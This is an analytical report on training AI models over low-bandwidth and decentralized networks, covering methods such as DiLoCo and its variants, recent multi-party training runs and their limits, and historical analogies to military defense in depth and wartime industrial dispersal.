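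Longer delays do more harm. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, tested a variant of DiLoCo that applies each averaged update a whole round late. With 134 million weights and four participants, its loss was 5% higher than plain DiLoCo's. Their method, LACCO, keeps two versions of the weights. While the chips train one version, the network averages the outer gradient of the other, so no update arrives a round late. In real runs of a model with 500 million weights over links of 0.5 gigabits per second, each round took 54 seconds, down from 101 with DiLoCo, and the final loss was only 0.2% higher. But the difference in loss grew with longer local phases. It reached 3% for the smallest model at 75 local steps, so LACCO may work poorly over home connections that need hundreds of steps.

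Koneputugodage and colleagues let each participant begin the next round from its own weights while the network averages everyone's weights in the background, so the copies of the model don't have to agree at the start of a round. In their simulation of eight machines with 200-megabit links, this raised the share of time the chips spent computing from 53% to 100%, and a run on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. In actual training runs, the method reached a final perplexity of 15.9, compared with 15.5 for DiLoCo and 14.9 for full synchronization.

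The problem is much easier for data centers, because even an ordinary connection between them carries gigabits per second. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing half the time on a model with 671 billion weights. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo are both synchronous, so one slow or broken participant still delays all the others. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and runs the outer optimizer. The syncer needs only ordinary processors, not AI chips.

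In the experiments the model consists of 24 fragments, and the syncer handles one per training step, so each fragment gets its turn every 24 steps. For each fragment, the syncer goes through the following sequence:

1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. The quorum is usually a single learner.
2. It then waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that slower learners can join in. The exchange may take up to two training steps without delaying anyone, and the grace window uses only part of the time left over.
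3. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and averages the changes. A learner's contribution counts for more if it has processed more text since the last exchange, and for more again if it did so in fewer steps.
4. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their own version.

A learner that has been absent for a long time rejoins by copying the current weights from a healthy one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also changed how the learners' updates are averaged. The updates point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of M of them is shorter than each one by a factor of about √M. For most of the model, they therefore average the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised average scores on image tests from 28 to 34.

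The grace window was essential. In one experiment, the team combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, whose speeds differed by 18%, and added further random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput, the useful share of machine time, was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the syncer mostly merged one learner at a time and the average score on image tests fell from 38 to 26. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and raised the score to 37.

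The best-known figures for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a simulation of hardware failures. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so with 1.2 million chips there is a failure every 26 seconds. "Elastic" in the table means that training can drop failed machines and continue with the rest, as Google did for Gemini 2.5.

| Simulated chips | Goodput, ordinary training | Goodput, elastic training | Goodput, Decoupled DiLoCo with 8 learners |
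|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88% with 27%. The fairer comparison is with 58%, since Google already trains elastically. The advantage is also smaller for clusters of a size that exists today. Colossus 2, with around 440,000 processors including its next phase, would fall between the middle rows. The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily and calls it aggressive. The simulated chips also fail independently, unlike chips in a blackout or an attack. All the learners depend on the syncer, which the team runs on very stable machines with regular checkpoints, but the simulation covers only failures of the learners' chips.

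To see whether failures harm the model, the team replayed the simulated failures in real training runs that used on the order of a thousand chips. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens under the simulated failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. Elastic training under the same conditions gave 69.7 and 59.4. The largest model in the quality tests, with 9 billion weights, also matched elastic training on text and scored about a point lower on images.

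Google DeepMind also trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as with all learners in one place, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The team calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. The test shows that learners can complete the exchange while they compute, without slowing training, over ordinary links between data centers. The team published only speeds for this run, and DeepSeek v3 has more than 50 times as many weights as this model.

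A company with several data centers, unlike a home user, could use the method to train on spare chips. In one test, the team started with four learners and added up to twelve more as capacity became available. The run finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for conventional training given the same extra chips.

### What each additional participant costs

DiLoCo's quality falls as the number of participants grows. Charles and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss with that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text:

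| Weights in the model | 2 participants | 4 participants | 8 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The negative figures come from the outer optimizer, which improves training even with a single participant. The penalty is smaller for larger models, and the authors expect that trend to continue, but their largest run gives some reason for doubt. Curves fitted to the smaller models imply that training with four participants should slightly outperform ordinary training at 10 billion weights, but the measured loss was 0.3% higher. The settings were not tuned specifically for that run, which may explain the difference.

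Epoch AI reads these results as meaning that going from one participant to eight costs as much quality as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. It then extrapolates. Ten thousand participants are about 4.4 successive eightfold increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is 6, so a run with 10,000 participants would need six times the compute. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their runs together gives a somewhat higher cost:

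loss = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel the effect of M participants, the developer has to increase compute by a factor of M^0.24. This factor is 1.6 for eight participants and about 9 for 10,000.

Experiments with more participants suggest that both extrapolations are too low. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 512 million weights. With eight participants and AdamW, the standard rule for local training steps, the loss rose by 1.7%, as Charles and colleagues had found at a similar size. With 96 participants, it rose by 12%. Making up for that increase would take around ten times the compute, whereas the formula predicts three times. The penalty should be smaller for a much larger model, but nobody has measured how much smaller with this many participants.

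Belilovsky and colleagues also found that most of the penalty appeared even when the participants averaged their weights after every step. This means it does not come mainly from drift, the earlier explanation, in which copies that train alone for many steps grow apart. They identified a cause in how AdamW divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A campus averages the gradients before dividing, but each DiLoCo participant divides first, using a noisy estimate from its own small share of the batch, so averaging the results gives a different answer. In the 671-billion-weight example, 10,000 participants would each get only about 6,300 of the 63 million tokens in a batch.

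Methods from two 2026 papers reduce the penalty considerably. In one, Belilovsky and colleagues replaced AdamW with SPlus, which re-expresses each update in coordinates that vary nearly independently and keeps only the sign of each component. This prevents any direction from dominating the noise, and participants don't need to estimate the components' typical sizes. With 96 participants, the loss was only 2% higher than with SPlus on a single cluster. It was 3.9% higher than with the best single-cluster method they tested, a penalty equivalent to needing about twice the compute.

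Horoi and colleagues' method, IsoLoCo, keeps the local steps the same but changes the averaging. It splits the averaged update for each block of weights into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. Most of the benefit came from weakening the few strongest directions. With 128 participants and a model of 178 million weights, IsoLoCo's loss was 9.7% higher than with ordinary training, compared with 16.5% higher for DiLoCo. Neither group tested models with more than a billion weights.

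### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold the whole model, and the example model's weights take up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone. In tests by Koneputugodage and colleagues, a model with 3 gigabytes of weights used about 28 gigabytes during training. Home computers therefore could not join the example run, however fast their connections were.

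Pipeline parallelism avoids this problem by dividing the layers among machines. Each machine passes its intermediate results for each token, called activations, to the next, and the corresponding gradients travel back. This suits large models, according to Epoch AI, which cites a 2023 paper on a method called SWARM. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of each token's activations but quadruples the calculation per layer, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

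The volume of data is still too large for home connections without compression. If each machine in the example passes on 7,000 16-bit numbers per token, a batch of 63 million tokens would occupy a 60-megabit-per-second link for 2.7 days, counting both directions. Pluralis Research, the startup where Koneputugodage and colleagues work, trains the model so that the activations always lie in a small subspace, and both machines store a description of that subspace. If the 7,000 numbers can vary in only 70 independent ways, the sender needs to transmit only 70 numbers. The method can shrink the data by up to a factor of 100.

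In the example, the time per batch would fall from 2.7 days to about 40 minutes. That is still far more than the 37 seconds available, so the developer would need about 65 pipelines running in parallel, each processing its own part of the batch. The pipelines would hold copies of the same layers. The developer would have to keep those copies in sync, and could use DiLoCo to do so. By the end of 2025, Pluralis had used compressed pipelines to train a model with 8 billion weights.

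### Why reinforcement learning needs less bandwidth

During pretraining, every participant produces an update as large as the model itself, but in reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts produce only text. A 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes, which a 60-megabit-per-second connection sends in a few milliseconds. If a machine drops out, the only effect is that fewer attempts arrive.

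Researchers call this kind of training asynchronous when the attempts come from slightly outdated weights. These attempts are still useful because a correct solution to a math problem remains correct even if the model has changed since writing it. Before adjusting the weights, the updating machines run each attempt through the current model to calculate how likely that model would have been to write it, which takes some extra computation.

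Developers can shift even more of the work to the generating machines. If all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect discarded such sets of attempts before they reached the updating machines. The generating machines therefore had to produce more attempts for each update, which takes very little bandwidth.

Slow connections still limit how quickly the generating machines receive new weights. At 60 megabits per second, a model with 32 billion weights, the size of INTELLECT-2, takes 2.4 hours to download at 16 bits per weight. The 671-billion-weight model takes about 50 hours. If attempts may be at most five updates old, the developer could update that model only about once every 10 hours, unless the participants had faster connections or received compressed weights. Each generating machine, or group of machines,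 also needs enough memory to run the whole model. The updating machines must still exchange gradients with one another, so they benefit from fast links, as in pretraining.

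## How far has training over the ordinary internet come?

Separate owners have jointly trained several models with these methods. The largest known to be finished is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025.

| Run | End date | Weights | Machines at one time | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
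|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | up to 20, with 8 B200s each | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | about 105, mostly with one chip each | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | – |
| Orion-100B (system test) | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 48, with one A100 each | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | – |

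The totals for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B come from the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

These projects began very small. In 2021 volunteers using consumer hardware took 22 days to complete a training run that would have taken eight Nvidia V100 chips over three months, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

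INTELLECT-1 was far larger, but Prime Intellect approved its contributors in advance. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) calculate that INTELLECT-1's chips spent about 82% of the time computing, and they measured the finished model's MMLU score at 32.7%. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model trained with about 40% more compute, scored 41.7%. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from the startup Nous Research, scored 24.2% after training on 1.2 trillion tokens, no better than guessing.

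Reinforcement learning spread to many more machines. In 2025, over 800 machines generated attempts at problems for INTELLECT-2. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished model that could already reason, so the run is weak evidence that such a network could train a model of that size from scratch. Nous Research refined Hermes 4.3, a model with 36 billion weights, entirely on its own internet network. It also started from another developer's model, so the same caveat applies. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting. Epoch AI thinks INTELLECT-3's success prepares the way for larger runs over the internet, but the choice of a centralized setting may equally mean that Prime Intellect found one cluster more practical.

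Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the hardware, and at least 70 participants contributed. Each needed a data center server with at least eight B200 GPUs, which rents for about $50 an hour. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by an infrastructure vendor, misleadingly describes the participants as anonymous miners on home connections.

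In each round, participants trained alone for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then exchanged updates. They divided most of each update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants carried whatever this compression left out into later rounds, a method called error feedback. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

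Lidin and colleagues report this result for connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those limits are hard to reconcile with 70 seconds. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant downloads updates from up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates at 500 megabits per second takes about 10 minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of 4 gigabits per second. Either way, each participant has to download more as the number of participants grows, so this way of exchanging updates is unsuitable for thousands of them.

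Covenant-72B was a clear advance in quality. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which used nearly twice the compute, and the 65.5% of K2, a conventionally trained model that used similar compute. It did slightly worse than both on several other tests. After further training as a chatbot, it solved 64% of a set of school math problems, compared with K2's 79%. The comparison cannot show how much training over the internet reduced performance, because the models learned from different data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

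### Checking and paying strangers

An open run has to expect participants who copy others' work, send useless updates or try to damage the model. Covenant AI, the startup behind the run, used a system called Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain and pays participants in digital tokens. A validator, who deposits tokens and grades the others, follows these steps in each round:

1. It checks quickly whether each participant is active and working from the current model.
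2. For a sample of participants, it applies the update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small amount of text.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that the participant was not assigned. If the update helps more there, the participant gets a negative score, because it has probably copied someone else's work.
4. It combines these results with the participant's record and selects up to 20 updates. Before averaging, the system rescales them so that no single update dominates.

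With these checks, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, but the updates of only 16.9 were used in the model, so about 31% of the submitted work had no effect. Some of the unused work came from participants deliberately kept in reserve to replace any who dropped out. Counting all the unused work as lost time reduces the useful share of the chips' time from 94.5% to about 65%.

Gauntlet also shifts trust from the participants to the validators. The validator with the largest deposit also maintains the saved copies of the model that latecomers start from, according to *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B.

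A month after the run, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it centrally. According to BlockEden.xyz, Dare sold tokens worth about $10 million and the token's price fell by 20 to 28%. Such a fall cuts every participant's pay at once. Others used the public code to restart the network without the team that had built it.

### Runs since March 2026

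The restarted network, renamed Teutonic, planned to train a model with a trillion weights in May 2026, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes Steeves promising this. The network's first finished model, in August, had 8.6 billion weights.

Teutonic also stopped combining the participants' updates. Each participant trained a copy of the current best model alone, with any data and hardware, and the new version replaced the best model only if its loss was reliably lower on the same text. The participant who had trained the current best model collected all the rewards. Training separately needs almost no bandwidth, but the work behind failed challenges is wasted. dendriteholdings' model description, *Teutonic-I 10B*, reports that only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded in 70 days. Adding participants only gives the network more attempts at the next improvement.

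Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Its description does not give the total compute or identify the training data, which may have included test questions and inflated the score. A successor with 110 billion weights followed, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes only its random starting weights, before any training.

Pluralis showed that much smaller machines can take part. Its Pluralis-8B run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), split a model into seven stages and let outsiders join the middle five. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines contributed, at most about 60 at a time. Each needed a chip with 24 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Per unit of nominal processing power, the network handled 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

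The final loss was close to that of a run on a dedicated cluster. But the cluster run used the same compression and covered less than half as many steps, so the comparison shows that unreliable participants did little harm but does not measure how much compression hurt the result.

Pluralis still supplied much of the hardware. It ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each of the others, 44 in total. If its middle-stage machines matched the rest, Pluralis provided about 56% of the processing power. It also had machines in every stage and stored regular copies of the weights, although Avraham and colleagues emphasize that no participant ever holds the complete model.

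Pluralis admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, capping the number of participants to keep training stable. It also chose not to add machines to the last and slowest stage, because more copies of that stage would have drifted further apart. The whole pool had a nominal 16-bit speed equal to that of about 40 H100s.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a test of a training system by the company Macrocosmos, which did not produce a usable model. The test used 48 A100s in five American data centers, each on its own connection, to train three copies of a model with 100 billion weights. Typical connections carried about 0.9 gigabits per second up and 1.3 down. Macrocosmos stopped after about two days to save money, having trained on 1.1 billion tokens. A full run would need 2 trillion tokens at the usual 20 per weight, which would take seven years at Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens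 per second.

Macrocosmos reports that Orion trained at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place, but that figure excludes the 18% of the time spent synchronizing. Including it, the overall speed was closer to 53%. Longer training phases would reduce the share of time lost to synchronizing. Macrocosmos calls Orion the largest model trained this way, but 0G, a rival vendor, claims that a method it published in 2025 trained a model with 107 billion weights. Orion's training also used only about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B's.

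### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example implies that the largest training run up to October 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compared with Covenant-72B:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.8 × 10²³ ≈ 1,000

The gap has almost certainly widened since. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs of December 2026 use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Colossus 2 has enough hardware for a run of that size. At 30% of its chips' peak 8-bit speed, it could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

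Even a modest central cluster now exceeds what training over the internet has achieved. In August 2026 Marin, an academic project that publishes its work as it goes, began training a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of compute from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife for the run. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 racks holding 792 chips in total. That compute is almost six times what Covenant-72B used.

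### Will multi-party runs catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest multi-party runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. At that rate, they gain on the frontier by a factor of four every year:

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

Epoch's answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. Its rounded gap of 1,000 gives five years. The growth rate matters much more than this difference:

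| Yearly growth of multi-party runs | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5 years | 7 years |
| 10-fold | 10 years | 13 years |
| 5-fold | never | never |

Recent growth is closer to the last row. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, and no larger multi-party run is known to have finished in the nine months since. The 20-fold rate is high largely because it includes the tiny projects of 2020 and 2021. But a handful of runs is weak evidence of a trend in either direction, and one well-funded project could change it.

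Epoch AI does not think bandwidth will stop multi-party training from reaching frontier scale. Cutting INTELLECT-1's updates from 8 bits to 4 and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so compute could grow 64-fold. Exchanging updates while computation continues might allow another fourfold increase. Together these steps would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the compute used for Grok 4. Closing that gap would require faster connections or methods that nobody has combined at this scale, so Epoch's "likely feasible" is a judgment about how much further the technology can improve.

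Epoch mainly doubts whether these networks can gather enough hardware. Frontier companies have little reason to join because they can afford their own, more efficient data centers. That leaves smaller organizations and individuals, for whom Epoch draws on two precedents.

Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak in 2020. Sustained for 100 days, that speed would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the runs that produced GPT-4's generation of models. This is a generous estimate, because the peak was temporary and training would use only part of the machines' speed.

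The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose participants earn coins for calculations that secure the network. Epoch values their equipment at $30 billion, and the same sum could build an AI site of about a gigawatt and train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, so the $30 billion is a measure of how much money such a network can attract.

From these cases, Epoch concludes that multi-party runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold and that the fast growth could last three to six years. Those figures are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years.

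Even the higher ceiling would therefore stop the trend well before the five years the networks would need to catch up. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it would by then have reached 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 500 times what a network with Bitcoin's capital could manage. It might not get there, because a 100-day run of that size would need about 300 gigawatts with today's chips. If power or money slows the largest companies first, the gap could narrow without the networks growing 20-fold a year. Epoch's conclusion that the networks will not catch up this decade looks sound, and the evidence from 2026 strengthens it.

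### Idle and older hardware

Advocates reply that the networks can use hardware no longer wanted elsewhere. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) argues that small machines need no data center cooling and can run wherever power is cheap, such as beside a landfill that produces gas. A home computer can also contribute while its owner uses it for something else, so idle time matters little. Long considers cost secondary, because a network could train the best model if it gathered more compute than any company has.

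There is plenty of hardware in principle. One percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 157,000 H100-equivalents, over 400 times what Covenant-72B used at its peak. But five American companies owned most of the world's total, and they can use spare chips themselves or rent them out.

Older chips rent for less, but the same amount of computing can cost more on them. Cruz points out that an A100 costs $1.25 an hour, so the 16 that hold one copy of Orion-100B cost $20, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B participant. But a B200 costs five times as much as an A100 and has about seven times its peak 16-bit speed, so at these prices the same amount of computing costs over 40% more on A100s. The argument for saving money with cheaper hardware is stronger for machines that a cloud company can reclaim at short notice, which rent at discounts of up to 90%. Macrocosmos has yet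 to show that Orion can run at full scale on such machines.

So far, these networks have mostly used data center hardware. Covenant-72B and Orion-100B ran on data center chips, which need the usual cooling. Pluralis-8B used mainly consumer and workstation chips, but the typical outside machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home computer.

Long also expects payment to attract far more hardware than volunteering. As evidence, he compares Bitcoin's average power use in 2022, about 17 gigawatts, with the 240 megawatts that the AI chips Meta planned to buy in 2024 would draw. Bitcoin uses over ten times as much power as Colossus 2, but its machines cost so much less per watt than AI chips that the two sets of equipment are worth about the same. A training network would have to pay its participants enough to justify a similar investment. The token tied to Covenant-72B's network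 had a market value of about $1.5 billion at its 2026 peak, a twentieth of what Bitcoin's equipment is worth.

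## What does defense in depth do for territory, and what would its equivalent be for compute?

A scattered network that trains weaker models than a campus could still be worth having if it survived an attack that destroyed the campus. This hope draws on the military idea of defense in depth, in which a defender expects to lose the outer positions and relies on what lies behind them to absorb, delay and eventually reverse the attack.

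### Giving ground

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who served with the Russian army against Napoleon in 1812, devoted a chapter of *On War* (Book VI) to retreat into the interior of a country. In his account, the defender withdraws voluntarily, keeps the army intact and fights just enough to slow the invader. The invader has to leave garrisons behind, guard ever longer supply lines and feed an army from land the defender has already stripped. The defender falls back on its own depots and reinforcements until it is strong enough to attack. Napoleon's main army had shrunk by around two thirds by the time it reached Moscow.

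Defense in depth works only in a large country, and the provinces left to the enemy suffer badly. Clausewitz criticized the cordon, a long line of small posts meant to protect a whole border, because a strong attack can break through it. So a defender can spread its forces widely and still have no depth.

The strategist Edward Luttwak applied a similar distinction to Rome in *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (2016, first published in 1976). In his account, Rome at first let client states absorb attacks, then defended a permanent frontier from about 117 CE. Later it let invaders cross the border, and strongholds behind it held out while large mobile armies came to fight the invaders inside the province. This preserved the empire's armies, but the people living in the province bore the damage.

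Historians have disputed for decades whether Rome's frontier defenses followed a strategy. Luttwak, in *Roman Rebuttal*, recalls critics who denied that Rome could have had a strategy without accurate maps or trained staff officers. Benjamin Isaac's *The Limits of Empire* (1990) argued that many eastern forts guarded roads and policed the local population. Kagan (2006) judged that the critics had undermined parts of Luttwak's work. But the London Review of Books reviewer of *The Grand Strategy of the Byzantine Empire* was convinced that the pattern of fortifications could not have arisen by accident. Lacey, in *Letter to the Editor*, calls his book the first book-length defense of Luttwak's position in almost five decades.

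The dispute is mostly about whether emperors planned the system. Either way, stopping an attacker at the border is different from defeating one inside it, but Rome is weak evidence that anyone can design a defense in depth and make it work.

The phrase "defense in depth" covers at least five things, and a defender can have some without the others. The first is retreat, which in Clausewitz's account trades space for time. The second is successive barriers, such as the walls of a fortress, and this is what computer security engineers usually mean by the phrase. The third is reserves, which let an army replace what it loses. The fourth is concealment, which makes the attacker waste effort searching. The fifth is the ability to counterattack, which Clausewitz considered essential because a defender who never strikes back eventually runs out of room.

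### German aircraft factories

Factories are a closer precedent for data centers than provinces are, because factories also produce something and depend on supplies. Germany's aircraft industry is especially well documented because American investigators examined its plants and records and interrogated its managers at the end of the Second World War.

In February 1944, with Allied bombers reaching targets all over Germany, the government ordered the whole aircraft industry to disperse. Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the program, planned to break up 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. The number had reached about 300 when the war ended, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Engine makers spread from about 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944.

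*The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1945) reports that the German air force accepted 8,295 aircraft in 1939, 15,596 in 1942 and 39,807 in 1944, the year of the heaviest attacks. This increase is weak evidence that dispersal worked, because most of the industry had been working a single shift, with at least twice the plant and equipment it needed, and managers had planned the increase of early 1944 six to nine months ahead. The investigators thought that the plants Germany had in 1941 could probably have matched the peak if left undisturbed.

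The US Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate of lost production is more informative. Between July 1943 and December 1944, Germany built about 53,000 aircraft and lost the production of another 18,000, roughly half because of wrecked plants and half because of dispersal itself. Dispersal therefore accounted for about 9,000 lost aircraft, or 13% of the 71,000 Germany might otherwise have built. The investigators also judged that without dispersal the total loss would probably have been as large or larger. On that judgment, dispersal prevented at least as much lost production as it caused, which is a much weaker claim than the output figures suggest.

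The inefficiency had several causes. One senior industrialist estimated that dispersed production needed 20% more workers, including people to move and inspect parts. There were too few capable managers for hundreds of small plants, and changing a design at all of them became nearly impossible. Each plant also assembled its parts on jigs, frames that hold the pieces in position, and had to check them regularly against master tools so that a wing from one town would fit a fuselage from another. As transport deteriorated, the master tools could not always reach the plants. Developers who train copies of a model at separate sites have much the same problem when they synchronize the weights.

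Transport was the most serious weakness. Plants that made parts of the same aircraft sometimes stood several hundred miles apart, and when Allied bombing disrupted the railways in late 1944, assembly points ran short of parts. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that "dispersal defeated itself". The earlier summary puts more weight on fuel. Germany made its aviation gasoline at 13 synthetic oil plants and three smaller ones, huge complexes that were hard to break up. Their output fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September.

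Leuna, the largest of these plants, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. After the first raid, several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. But repair alone was not enough against repeated raids. Allied bombers returned 21 times, and the plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

Hiding worked better. The Allies lost track of the German aircraft industry once it had scattered, and their official estimate of its 1944 output, 22,440 aircraft, was 44% too low. Messerschmitt, a leading manufacturer, built more than a dozen small wooden factories in forests. At Horgau, 845 workers assembled wings, noses and tails for jet fighters under trees whose tops met overhead. Allied intelligence never established the exact location of any forest factory. These factories were also quick and cheap to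 build. One at Gauting took two months and cost 700,000 marks, while an underground plant at Kematen cost over 4 million and was still unfinished after ten months. But forest factories existed only in the last months of the war, so the Allies had little time to learn how to find them.

Moving factories underground protected the machines but not the power, water and transport they needed. Daimler-Benz moved engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. In March 1945 a raid on a nearby railway bridge shook loose only a few rocks in the tunnels, but it damaged the power cables, the main water plant, the railway and the access road. The company's managers concluded that an underground plant could not function during air attacks without its own power and water.

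### The Soviet evacuation

When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union had no plan to move its factories out of the enemy's reach, because its war plans did not contemplate retreat. Harrison (2008) writes in *Industry and the Economy* that Stalin ordered the first moves within three days. By the end of the year, more than 1,500 enterprises had left for the east, and the evacuation may have involved up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets. Other counts differ slightly. The historian Mikhail Mukhin gives 1,350 large defense enterprises for the second half of 1941, and Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* gives 1,523 for 1941 and 1942 together.

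About 100 of the plants made aircraft or their parts. Soviet aircraft output was 10,500 in 1940, 15,000 in 1941 and over 25,000 in 1942, according to VVS Air War's *The Evacuation of the Soviet Aviation Industry in 1941* (2016). Mukhin finds that military production as a whole fell significantly in late 1941 and early 1942, a drop that these yearly totals don't show.

How quickly an evacuated plant restarted depended on conditions at its new site. The Kharkov tractor factory was evacuated in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Some other factories evacuated that year were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. About 14,000 of the 24,500 people employed at Rybinsk's engine factory moved with it to Ufa. The receiving regions had not prepared the power, transport or housing that the new arrivals needed.

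The evacuation also did not save the country by itself. Harrison judges that in 1942 the Soviet economy was close to collapse and could have kept up its war effort for only a few more months. The evacuation gave the country time, and victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and growing Allied aid then stabilized the economy.

### How many links a network needs

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the American research institute RAND, studied how a military communications network could keep working after a nuclear attack. He counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and still connected to the largest group of intact stations. He measured connections by redundancy level, where level one is the smallest number of links that joins all the stations and level three is three times as many.

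Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, simulated attacks on a square grid of 324 stations. With a redundancy level of about three, even very heavy attacks did negligible harm beyond the loss of the stations themselves. Redundancy above three or four added little. With all stations intact, the network worked almost normally even when each link was out of service half the time. Beyond a certain level of attack, however, the network deteriorated fast.

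Baran also calculated what it would take to cut a network in two along a line crossed by 32 links. If each weapon has an even chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs nine weapons per link, or 288, to be over 90% sure of success:

(1 − 0.5⁹)³² ≈ 0.94

With eight per link, the chance is only 88%. These results assume that stations can send a message along any surviving path. When Baran instead gave each pair of stations three fixed routes, the network lost much more of its capacity to communicate, even under light damage.

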